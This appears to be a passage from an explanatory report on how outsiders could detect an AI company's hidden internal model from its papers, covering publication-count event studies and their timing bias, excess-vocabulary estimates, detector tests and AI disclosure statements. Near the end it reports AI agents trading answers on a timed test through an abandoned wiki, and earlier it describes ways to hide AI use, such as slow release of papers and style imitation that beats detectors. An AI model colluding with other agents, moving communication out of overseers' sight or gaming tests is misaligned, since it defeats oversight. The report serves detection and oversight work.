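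They then applied inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and a program learns behavior that collects them. The inverse method is used to infer rewards that would explain observed behavior. For example, if many drivers take different streets to the same station, one can estimate how attractive each street must be to someone going there, and then recognize a new driver who is probably going there too. Thomas and colleagues did this for four destinations on their map, including the cell with the OPAL paper, using 14 to 18 example paths for each.

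Bayesian goal inference turns these estimates into a prediction. When an author moves from cell $s$ to cell $s'$, the method calculates how the move changes the chance of reaching a goal $G$:

$$\text{support for } G = \frac{P(s' \to G)}{P(s \to G)}$$

Here $P(s \to G)$ is the total probability of all the paths from $s$ to $G$ that the model considers. If a move raises the chance of reaching a goal from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 2, and the move counts in favor of that goal. The method also accounts for how often earlier authors went from the starting cell to the goal. It adds up the evidence from all the moves so far and guesses the goal with the highest resulting probability.

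The method picked the right destination for three of the five authors within two moves, at least 11 moves before they reached it. It didn't pick the fourth author's destination until the eleventh move. For the fifth, the OPAL cell and another destination were still practically tied near the end.

That is 60% early on and 80% later, but the test was very small. With four possible destinations, someone guessing at random would get at least three of the five authors right about 10% of the time. The authors also wrote the final paper together, so they are not independent tests.

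A bigger problem is that all five authors did reach the OPAL paper, so a program that always answered "OPAL" would have scored 100%. The researchers give no false positive rate. To measure one, they would have needed to test the method on authors who seemed to be heading for the reactor paper but then did something else.

The test also relied on hindsight. The researchers already knew the outcome and drew the map from the work of the people who had achieved it. The reactor had also started operating in August 2006, about two years before the paper that the method was meant to predict, so predicting the paper would not have meant predicting the reactor. Thomas and colleagues fairly present the work as a proof of concept.

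With a larger test and a measured error rate, the method might show that an AI company's researchers are moving toward a subject such as automated research. But companies often announce such plans themselves. Changes in researchers' topics reveal what they want to achieve, but would look much the same whether they were using a secret model, a public one or no AI at all.

### Misleading papers and secret programs

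A published work can also arouse suspicion by being unusually frank. In 2009 the Brazilian physicist Dalton Barroso published a book on the physics of nuclear explosives, with simulations of detonations and a description of an American warhead. Secrecy News' *Brazil Book on Nuclear Weapons Draws Scrutiny* (2009) cites Brazilian press reports that the IAEA wanted the book recalled and feared a renewed interest in weapons. Arms Control Wonk (2014) confirms that the agency asked questions, and adds that the book began as a doctoral thesis at a military engineering institute and that Barroso worked at an army research center.

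Brazil's defense minister replied that the book's free circulation proved there was no secret program. Barroso made the same argument, and said that the data came neither from experiments nor from secret sources. Neither account connects the book to a weapons program, so this was probably a false alarm, although a lack of public evidence doesn't rule a program out. The minister's argument has some force, since a government with a bomb project would probably have stopped the book. But it isn't proof, because governments don't always know what their scientists are publishing, as Egypt's case suggests.

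Flerov took silence as a sign of secret work, while the publication of Barroso's book reportedly worried the IAEA. Either inference can be reasonable in its setting, but silence and publication can't both raise the odds of a hidden program for the same subject and the same organization. If a paper makes a hidden program more likely, the lack of one must make it less likely, at least slightly. Analysts who don't decide beforehand which way a paper would count can find support for their suspicions whether or not one appears.

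Papers can be false as well. Fowler, Bergner and Nitisa (2022) warn in *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* that mistaken or deliberately misleading material, including scientific literature, could compromise the work of nuclear analysts. Generative AI makes such material easier to produce, and Parada and colleagues report that the IAEA acknowledges this risk. A government could plant papers to implicate a rival, or publish many plausible ones on a subject to waste analysts' time. The IAEA can expose a planted paper by visiting the laboratory, but outsiders studying an AI company can't check its papers this way. They also have to consider that a company might exaggerate the role of an internal model to impress investors, a motive that nuclear inspectors rarely encounter.

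The method fails mainly when the people doing secret work don't publish it. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan* recounts how secret weapons programs in Iraq and North Korea exposed weaknesses in the inspection system and led the agency and its members to strengthen it in the 1990s. The improvements included environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol, which help when there are no published papers to check.

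South Korea's laser program was an intermediate case. Nautilus Institute's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, a survey of the open literature, found extensive research on laser isotope separation, most of it clearly intended for industry and medicine. It quotes the view that anyone who could enrich ytterbium, a metal with no role in bombs, could use the same technology to enrich uranium. A careful reader could have known that South Korea had the skill, but switching from ytterbium to uranium required only a different laser frequency and a few kilograms of metal. The government said that about 14 scientists took part in the uranium work with the approval of their institute's president, and that it did not learn of the work for four years.

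## Jumps in preprint output after AI adoption

The nuclear inspectors looked for particular experiments in papers. Outsiders could instead count papers, on the theory that an organization with a much stronger AI model would publish more. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with ordinary AI use, comparing scientists' output before and after the scientists seemed to start writing with AI. In 2025 they reported large jumps. Economists then showed that the method produces a jump even when AI has no effect. Nobody has records of which scientists used AI or when, so both sides have to rely on statistics.

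### How the researchers measured the jump

For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review. The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The researchers left out papers in the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway.

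They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract an AI wrote, and flagged the paper if the estimate was above 10%. They treated the month of an author's first flagged paper as the month the author adopted AI, and assumed that the author kept using it.

They then ran an event study, which compares output before and after a dated event, usually against a group that did not experience the event. Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, and counted each author's preprints in every month from January 2022 to June 2024. The comparison group was authors with no flagged papers, each of whom received a random "adoption" date. The model was a Poisson regression, a standard choice for counts:

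$$\log \mathbb{E}[y_{it}] = a_i + \lambda_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k D^k_{it} + \sum_{k \neq -1} \gamma_k D^k_{it}\, T_i$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of preprints that author *i* posts in month *t*, $a_i$ is the author's usual level of output, and $\lambda_t$ covers anything that affects everyone in that month. $D^k_{it}$ is 1 if the month is *k* months after the author's adoption date (or before it, if *k* is negative), and $T_i$ is 1 for adopters. The results are the coefficients $\gamma_k$, which compare adopters with the other group in month *k*, relative to the month just before adoption.

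These coefficients are differences in logarithms. To turn one into a percentage, one has to calculate $100 \times (e^{\gamma} - 1)$, and the gap between the two numbers grows with the size of the effect. The article gives output gains of 36.2% for arXiv, 52.9% for bioRxiv and 59.8% for SSRN. These appear to be coefficients multiplied by 100, because a table in the supplement lists the same estimates as 0.362, 0.529 and 0.598. If so, the gains are larger than the published percentages:

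| Repository | Coefficient | Gain it implies | Extra papers a year (separate linear model) | Average papers per author in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.362 | 44% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 0.529 | 70% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 0.598 | 82% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The linear model suggests a smaller effect. The extra papers it estimates equal 30% to 40% of the average author's yearly output, though that average includes authors in the sample who did not adopt AI.

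Kusumegi and colleagues checked their result in many ways, including with other detectors and thresholds and separately in 148 arXiv fields, 138 of which showed a gain. They warned that the adoption date might depend on how productive an author was, and that their design could not establish cause and effect. But most of their checks dated adoption from the first flagged paper, so an error in that rule would affect the results for nearly every field and detector in the same direction.

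### Why the first flagged paper falls in a busy month

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that there is such an error. Suppose the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, whatever the author did. The chance that it flags at least one of the *n* papers an author posts in a month is

$$P(\text{at least one flag}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

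With *p* = 0.3, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 30% in a month with one paper and 76% in a month with four. Authors are therefore more likely to be recorded as adopting AI in a busy month. The month before adoption can't contain a flagged paper, since the adoption date would then have been earlier, and a month with few papers is more likely to have no flagged papers. Output in this baseline month is therefore unusually low. Nothing restricts the months after adoption, so output returns to its ordinary level, which looks like a gain.

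The size of this false gain is easy to derive if an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which is what happens when papers appear independently at a steady rate. To find the expected output in the month before adoption, weight each possible number of papers by the chance that none of them gets a flag:

$$\mathbb{E}[n \mid \text{no flag}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[n(1-p)^n]}{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n]} = \frac{\mu(1-p)e^{-\mu p}}{e^{-\mu p}} = \mu(1-p)$$

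There is also a more intuitive way to get this. The author's flagged and unflagged papers behave like two independent streams, with means of μ*p* and μ(1 − *p*). In a month without flags, only the unflagged stream is left. After adoption both streams count again, and the mean is μ. The regression takes the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\gamma_{\text{false}} = \log \frac{\mu}{\mu(1-p)} = -\log(1-p)$$

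The author's own rate cancels out, so prolific and occasional authors show the same false jump. With *p* = 0.3, the coefficient is 0.36, an apparent gain of 43% even though AI had no effect on output.

With *p* = 0.3, an author who averages 0.2 papers a month, roughly the arXiv average, has an expected output of 0.14 papers in the month before adoption, 1.17 in the adoption month and 0.20 in each month after it. Kusumegi and colleagues left the adoption month out of their figure and their overall estimate because an adopter by definition posts something in that month. When Renault and colleagues put it back, the figure showed a sharp spike. But leaving out the adoption month doesn't correct the low output in the month before it, which is the baseline for all the other months.

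The comparison group doesn't correct for this either. Authors who are never flagged post unusually few preprints throughout the period when flags are possible, so they show no jump for the regression to subtract.

Dating AI adoption by an author's first AI-assisted paper biases the estimated change in output, even if the detector is perfect. Suppose an author starts using AI on 30% of papers and it saves no time. The first AI-assisted paper will still tend to appear in a busy month that follows a quiet one, so output will seem to jump at adoption.

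### False jumps in simulated and real data

Renault and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated authors whose output varied randomly around a fixed personal average for 30 months and was unaffected by AI. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. When they dated adoption from the first flagged paper, a standard statistical test found a positive effect in 99.8% of runs. When they assigned adoption dates at random, it found one in 4.9% of runs, close to the test's intended false-positive rate of 5%.

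They also rebuilt the arXiv study from public data. Their version gave an average coefficient of 0.36 after adoption, close to the original. Then they replaced the AI detector with rules that could not reveal anything about AI use:

- They flagged any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find". The average coefficient for the three words was 0.37.
- They flagged papers at random, at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The coefficients were 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44, with an average of 0.30.
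- They ran the AI detector on papers from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and got 0.11.

The random flags gave bigger jumps than the 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 that the formula predicts for the same rates. One likely reason is that real papers come in bursts. If an author posts three papers when a project ends and then nothing for months, busy and quiet months differ more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which increases the bias.

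When Kusumegi and colleagues raised the detector's threshold from 10% to 50%, the arXiv coefficient fell from 0.362 to 0.201. They thought the higher threshold was missing some real adopters and dating others too late, which would dilute the effect. In their critique, Renault and colleagues point out that a higher threshold also flags fewer papers, which lowers *p* and makes the false jump smaller, so the fall fits both explanations.

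The journal *PNAS* has published the critique, according to RITM, Renault's research center at Université Paris-Saclay. Renault and colleagues don't claim that AI has no effect on output, and they don't try to work out how much of the original estimate was real.

### How much of the jump was real?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, the original team, replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the bias exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result.

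They first object to the tests with meaningless flags. If AI makes authors more productive, those authors post more papers, and any rule that depends on the number of papers will tend to select them. A random flag would then capture part of the true effect. In their data, authors whom the detector had classified as adopters were about 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the random and keyword "adopters" as chance would predict. This is a fair objection to the tests on recent papers, but it doesn't apply to the simulation or to the data from before ChatGPT.

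They also object that the bias depends on how often the detector flags a paper, and the actual rate was 14.7%. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives a false coefficient of only 0.16. But the formula's estimates were too low for real data, so the team also flagged papers at random at the same rate. The AI detector's coefficients were higher than those from random flags by 0.119 on average, equivalent to about 13% more output. At the strict threshold, which flagged only 5.4% of papers, the difference was 0.183, or about 20%. If the whole jump came from timing, the AI detector's coefficients should have been no higher than those from random flags in either case.

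The bias could account for much of the published arXiv coefficient of 0.362. If the detector's average coefficient in this test was close to that figure, the random flags, which contain no information about AI, must have produced about 0.24, or two thirds of it. That fits the critics' tests, which gave 0.16 for a 10% rate and 0.31 for a 20% rate. Some of the 0.24 may be a true effect that the random flags picked up.

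Kusumegi and colleagues also tried four designs that avoid the quiet baseline month or allow for it:

- They identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17.3%, or 25.1% with the strict threshold. This comparison has no control group, so anything that raised output generally between 2022 and 2024 is included.
- They added future adopters to the comparison group and matched authors by how many papers they posted in the adoption month. The future adopters' own timing bias then roughly cancels that of the adopters. The coefficient was 0.068, a gain of about 7%. The team considers this a lower bound, because some authors in the comparison group later start using AI as well.
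- They dropped adoption dates altogether and tested whether an author's average AI score in one quarter predicted output in the next. It did.
- They flagged the same small share of papers in different ways. Flagging the 0.2% with the highest AI scores gave an estimate 15.3% above the one from flagging the 0.2% with the lowest scores, though timing should have affected both equally.

None of these designs showed a significant gain when the team applied them to papers from before ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the detector was picking up something real. But the gains in output that remain range from about 7% to 25%, well below the 44% that the original arXiv coefficient implies.

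The reply makes no causal claim either. A scientist who wins a grant and hires two students will publish more, and may well start using AI at about the same time.

### Studies that date AI use in other ways

Researchers can use ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 as a common start date instead of inferring when each author adopted AI from their papers. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, did this for 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They matched each apparent AI user with a similar researcher who showed no sign of using it. In an October 2026 revision, they estimate that the users published 19% more peer-reviewed papers in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. These are percentage changes calculated from the coefficients.

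The common date removes the quiet baseline month, but Filimonovic and colleagues still use what people published afterwards to decide who is an AI user. An author counts as a user if certain words typical of AI text make up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts after 2022 than before. If an author had never used those words, one appearance is enough, and every extra paper adds another chance of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each paper has a 20% chance of containing such a word whether or not its author used AI. An author with one new paper has a 20% chance of counting as a user, and an author with five has a 67% chance. The "users" would then include too many people who happened to publish a lot, and the study would find a gain even if AI didn't increase output.

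It isn't clear how much this matters. The estimate for 2025 stayed above 50% under several stricter definitions of a user, but those definitions also rely on text published after 2022. Matching people on their earlier output doesn't help, because the selection depends on their later output.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, used a measure that is less exposed to this problem. They estimated the average share of AI-written sentences in biomedical authors' papers, which doesn't automatically rise when someone publishes more. They compared the change in this share from 2021–2022 to 2023–2024 with the change in the number of papers and found only a modest link. Among first authors, a ten-percentage-point increase in the AI share was associated with about 0.25 more papers.

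Another approach is to count all submissions to one venue instead of tracking individual authors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a study of the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Much of the increase was in manuscripts that a commercial detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. The original team cites this study in its defense. The study avoids the dating error, but it can't show that individual scientists became more productive, because the journal may have attracted more authors.

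The safest approach is to randomize who gets the AI and when. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a randomized experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, in which some authors received AI feedback on their papers. These authors were 12.55% more likely than the others to post a revision in the following month. The experiment measured revisions, which take much less work than new papers, so it doesn't settle the dispute over output.

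Using public AI models is therefore probably associated with higher output, though the size of the increase is uncertain, so a 20% rise at one company would be weak evidence that it has a hidden model. The arXiv data end in June 2024, and public models have improved a lot since, so the gain from using them may now be much larger.

### Dating the start of hidden AI use

An investigator who suspects an AI company of using a hidden model faces the same timing problem. Dating the start of hidden use from the first paper that looks too good, then comparing the company's output before and after that date, introduces the error that Renault and colleagues described.

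The error can be small if suspicious papers are rare. If only 2% of ordinary papers look suspicious, the formula gives a false gain of 2% in the months after the first suspicious paper. But an investigator would naturally include the month of that paper in the period of hidden use, which can make the error much larger for a small team. If a team with no hidden model publishes one paper a month on average, it will publish about two in the month of its first suspicious paper, the suspicious one plus its usual output. Over the three months starting then, it averages 1.33 papers a month, against 0.98 in the month before, an apparent gain of 36%. For a laboratory that publishes ten papers a month, the same mistake adds only a few percent.

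If the company uses the hidden model on some of its papers, output will seem to rise after the first of those papers even if the model saves no time. Knowing exactly which papers the model helped to write would not fix the comparison, for the same reason that a perfect detector doesn't.

The date of adoption should come from a source other than the papers. A former employee might say when staff got access to the model, or a company might reveal when it finished training. For example, an analyst could check whether OpenAI's output changed, compared with similar laboratories, during the six months it had GPT-4 in house before release. The date of a public disclosure is less useful, since it only shows that the model existed by then. The analyst also has to allow for the delay between doing research and publishing it, and should choose the length of that delay before looking at the results,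 to avoid picking the one that gives the largest jump.

Without an outside date, an investigator could compare separate periods, using the reply's method. They would look for suspicious papers in one year, then compare output in the year before with output in the year after. This takes more than two years, which is too slow if the company's lead lasts only a few months.

An investigator can easily test any rule by replacing its flag with a meaningless one, such as the word "data" in an abstract. If output jumps as much after the first paper with that word as after the first suspicious paper, the jump is not evidence of a hidden model. As another check, the investigator can run the real rule on years before the company could have had such a model.

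Even with the right date, one company provides far less data than 100,000 authors. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten papers a month and a hidden model raises this by 25%. Over six months, the total would rise from about 60 to 75. If papers appear independently, chance alone would produce an increase that large about 9% of the time, but it would almost never produce a doubling to 120.

### Publishing a surge slowly

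A company that wants to hide a doubling in research output can release the extra papers gradually. If its researchers go from finishing 10 papers a month to 20, but it increases publication by only 3% a month, its publication rate will take about two years to reach 20 a month. In the first six months it would publish about 67 papers, compared with 60 in the six months before. Chance alone would produce an increase at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so an event study would probably miss the change even if the investigator knew the exact day the company started using the model.

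About 53 unpublished papers would accumulate after six months. Waiting would be a serious sacrifice for a university group, since rivals might publish the same results first and take the credit. A company can more easily wait, or never publish many of the papers.

Some of this smoothing is unintentional. Filimonovic and colleagues note that a paper published in 2023 may have been drafted before ChatGPT came out, and that such delays may explain some of the year-to-year growth in their estimates. A sudden change in how fast a laboratory works can therefore appear as a slow rise in its publications, which hiring or gradually improving public models would also produce.

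## Signs of AI in the text of papers

Few scientists disclosed using AI, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred from wording which ones had. Wording is now a fairly good guide to how much AI-assisted writing a field produces, but it is less reliable for a single paper. It is much less useful for detecting hidden models. Most biomedical papers now show signs of AI assistance, presumably almost all of it from public models, and the same sentence could come from a public chatbot or from a system that only one company has.

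### Words that suddenly became common

Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, overuse certain words. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. The researchers extended each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared it with the word's actual frequency, an idea they took from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

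Events and fashions change vocabulary too, so the study made the same comparison for earlier years. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them subject terms such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, and 379 of those were style words that could appear in a paper on anything, so a new research topic can't explain them.

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, AI must have helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Larger sets of words raise this minimum, because an AI-edited abstract without "potential" may contain "crucial" or "notably". Using two separate sets of words, Kobak and colleagues put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%.

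Two members of that team have since found a way to get closer to the true share. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that AI can only add a word to texts that would otherwise lack it. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. So out of 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word without AI, and 17 of those 67 gained it. Even if AI put "these" into every abstract it touched, it must have touched at least 17/67, or 25%. In general,

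$$\beta = \frac{q - p}{p_{\text{AI}} - p} \geq \frac{q - p}{1 - p}$$

where β is the share of texts that AI helped to write, *q* is the share that contain the word, *p* is the share that would contain it if people had written everything, and $p_{\text{AI}}$ is the share of AI-assisted texts that contain it. Nobody can observe $p_{\text{AI}}$ directly, but it can't be more than 1.

If the set has hundreds of words instead of one, almost every AI-assisted text contains at least one of them, so $p_{\text{AI}}$ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried word sets of different sizes, discarded those with very noisy results, and took the highest minimum as their estimate. They applied this method to the full texts of open-access biomedical papers and found signs of AI assistance in 52% of papers from 2024, 77% from 2025 and 89% from December 2025 alone.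 A paper counts even if AI helped with only one paragraph.

These estimates depend heavily on predicting how people would write without AI. One of the team's word sets appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If human writing had stayed at 83%, the formula would give an AI share of 71%, close to the team's own figure of 68% for that set, which also allows for the earlier trend. But if scientists had picked up the words from reading AI text, so that 88% of papers written without AI would now contain one, the share would be only 58%. In tests on simulated papers, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation kept human word use constant and so couldn't reveal this error. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents reported using AI to help with writing, which gives some support to the team's estimate.

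The word lists also go out of date. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) tracked 80 such terms across 1.25 million articles from one publisher, MDPI. Some terms became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others continued to rise. Newer models may overuse different words, and writers who know that "delve" looks suspicious can delete it.

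### Mixing human and machine sentences

Another way to measure AI writing is to compare papers with samples of human and AI text. For their study of 1.1 million papers, Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, took human sentences from papers that came out before ChatGPT. To get the AI sample, they had a model reduce paragraphs from human papers to outlines and then write the outlines up as full paragraphs. They treated new papers as a mixture of the two:

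$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

*P* and *Q* describe how often each word appears in human and AI sentences, and α is the share of sentences that AI substantially modified. The method finds the α that makes the words in the new papers most likely.

α is simple to estimate from a single word. Suppose the word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of sentences in new papers. Since 2% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, α is 25%. Liang and colleagues combined the evidence from the whole vocabulary.

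"Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers" estimated that by September 2024, AI had modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, but only 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in *Nature* and related journals. On test mixtures with a known AI share, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. The method also gave 2.4% to 3.4% for papers from November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and these are probably all false positives. An error of that size matters little for computer science, but it could be a third of the figure for mathematics. Having a model proofread human text raised the estimate by only about one percentage point, so the method mostly measures heavier rewriting. This is one reason its results are much lower than those of Holzwarth and colleagues. Another is that they count papers instead of sentences.

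Estimates of AI use in papers depend on the AI text that researchers use for comparison. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024. One estimated 18% and the other 35%, apparently because they used different models and prompts to generate the comparison text.

This dependence on samples is a serious obstacle to detecting a hidden model, because outsiders have none of its writing. Looking for excess vocabulary doesn't require a sample. If a company's papers suddenly filled with words that neither its staff nor the public models used much before, an analyst could notice the change without knowing what the model was.

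But one company publishes few papers. If a company published 120 abstracts a year, half of them contained "these", and the expected 33% were exactly right, chance variation alone would give the 25% estimate a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. For ten abstracts from a single month, the margin would be about 46 points. Full texts and larger word sets would help, but the analyst would also have to estimate the expected frequency from the company's own older papers, and there may be just as few of those.

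### Judging a single paper

Checking whether AI wrote a particular paper requires a detector, a program that classifies a single document as human or AI writing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors in the summer of 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before 2022. Three leading public models then wrote 297 passages from a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, and another 297 from five samples of an author's work and an instruction to imitate the style.

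| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations of an author missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Imitations of scientific writing missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors missed at most 0.7% of the text written from plain prompts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they missed an average of about 13% of the text written to imitate an author's style, and about 26% when that author was a scientist. Pangram missed none of the plainly prompted text, but it missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote in an author's style.

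The false positive rates look very good. Originality.ai flagged 4% of the human passages, but 16 of its 19 mistakes were in fiction and only one was in scientific writing. A detector that made no errors in the 495 passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, or 1.8% based on the 165 scientific passages alone. Several passages by the same author are also weaker evidence than the same number by different people.

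The scientific passages came from arXiv preprints, and *The rising tide pt1* (2026) warns that developers may have trained their detectors on preprints from before ChatGPT. A detector could then recognize human papers it had already seen and do worse on new ones. The choice of detector matters even more. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, report that open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text. The three commercial tools misclassified less than 1%, according to an account of the research from the Chicago Booth business school.

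The result on imitation matters most for a company that wants to hide its use of AI, because it has years of its own researchers' papers and could give a model as many samples as it likes. It might also do this for ordinary reasons, so that the drafts sound like the team. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand, which could hide more AI-written text. It also didn't test non-public models, and a detector trained on public models might miss one with a different style.

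Detectors and word counts can give very different totals for similar papers. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes a study in which the university's Richard She ran the detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles. Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of papers from 2025, while Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 77% for the same year from word counts. The two studies used different collections of papers, but the main difference is probably in what they count. A scientist who asks a chatbot to smooth out some sentences may add a few telltale words without producing a passage that reads like AI.

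Neither approach measures how much AI contributed to the research. Andrew Gray of University College London says that current tools can't distinguish fully generated text from text whose grammar AI has polished, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the 89% estimate. A model could also design and run a whole study that a person then writes up by hand, and the wording would show no sign of the model's role.

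### What authors disclose

A disclosure statement can tell readers which model was used and for what, which they can't learn from a paper's wording. For a long time, almost nobody wrote one. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had rules on AI, mostly requiring disclosure. AI writing grew as fast in those journals as in the rest. Among 75,172 full texts published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimate that about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. They searched only the methods and acknowledgments, and some journals collect disclosures in a form that readers never see, so the real gap may be a little smaller.

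Mathematicians have quickly become much more open about using AI. Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Six percent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In October, Abrishami reported that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model.

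For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), the mathematician Hendrik De Bie checked by hand all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September. Of these, 85 had no statement about AI, 6 stated that the authors had used none, and 8 reported using it only for things like language and figures. The other 53, just over a third, reported using it for the mathematics. De Bie thinks this probably underestimates actual use. The week was also unusual because it came soon after the news that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which may have made authors more willing to mention AI.

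A sixfold rise in acknowledgments over four months could reflect more AI use, more honesty about it, or both. The same rise in one company's papers might mean only that a manager had issued a new policy.

A missing AI statement is also weak evidence of a hidden model, even if researchers with such a model never add one. In De Bie's sample, 56% of papers had no statement, so a missing one would multiply the odds of a hidden model by about 1.8 at most. In the journals that He and Bu studied in early 2025, more than 99% of papers had none, so the odds would be practically unchanged. A missing statement will become stronger evidence as statements become normal. De Bie reports that Springer plans to require them for new submissions by the end of 2026, and *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) describes a similar rule at an economics journal. By the summer of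 2026, 25% to 50% of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing.

A company could satisfy such a rule by naming the public chatbot that corrected the grammar, while leaving out the internal model that found the result. A vague statement wouldn't look unusual, because some of the authors De Bie wrote to refused on principle to say which model they had used.

Disclosure rules are also weakly enforced. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist who helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, writes in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that its disclosure rule was vague and that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI, and half of those were hard to spot. One had polished opening pages that impressed expert reviewers who had not reached its empty proofs.

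One group of authors eventually admitted in their reply to the reviewers that AI had generated their entire submission, that they had never read it, and that they were testing whether such papers could get past referees. They also planned to use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model. Their admission confirmed that an organization or group was secretly producing papers with its own AI system. Because submissions were anonymous, Kretschmer couldn't tell who they were, though he suspects that AI companies were behind some of the AI-generated papers.

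### Why the wording doesn't identify the model

Signs of AI in a paper are weak evidence of a hidden model when most papers show them. If 89% of ordinary papers do, as in biomedicine at the end of 2025, finding them in a paper would raise the odds that its author used a hidden model by a factor of only 1.12, even if such a model left them in every paper. The factor would be larger in a field with less AI writing, but the author could still have used a public model. Kobak and colleagues note that their method can't separate the influence of different language models, even public ones.

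An analyst might collect text from every public model and look for papers that read like AI writing but match none of them. A hidden model could explain such a paper, but so could an unusual prompt, a public model that the company had retrained on its own documents, or a careful human editor. To tell these apart, the analyst would need a sample of the hidden model's writing.

If the company later releases the model, an analyst could collect samples of its text, list the words it overuses, and look for them in the company's papers from before the release. GPT-4 would be a natural test because OpenAI had it for six months before releasing it, but only a few months of OpenAI's papers would be useful, probably too few to show a change in vocabulary. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, partway through that period, and after that anyone could have produced similar text.

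### Tracing AI agents by their phrases

Text can sometimes point to one organization if it contains names or phrases much rarer than "delves". In September 2026 Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had been using an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding other sites where agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He had given his own AI agent the data from the original investigation and told it to search for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused.

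Volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. The original investigators added ten previously undisclosed sites to their report. OpenAI acknowledged only the German wiki.

This search had several advantages over reading papers. The volunteers started with a large sample of text they already had reason to link to one company. An invented name that appears almost nowhere else on the web is a far better clue than a word that thousands of scientists use. Nobody had edited the agents' posts before they went online. OpenAI's acknowledgment then confirmed part of the story, so the case has some ground truth.

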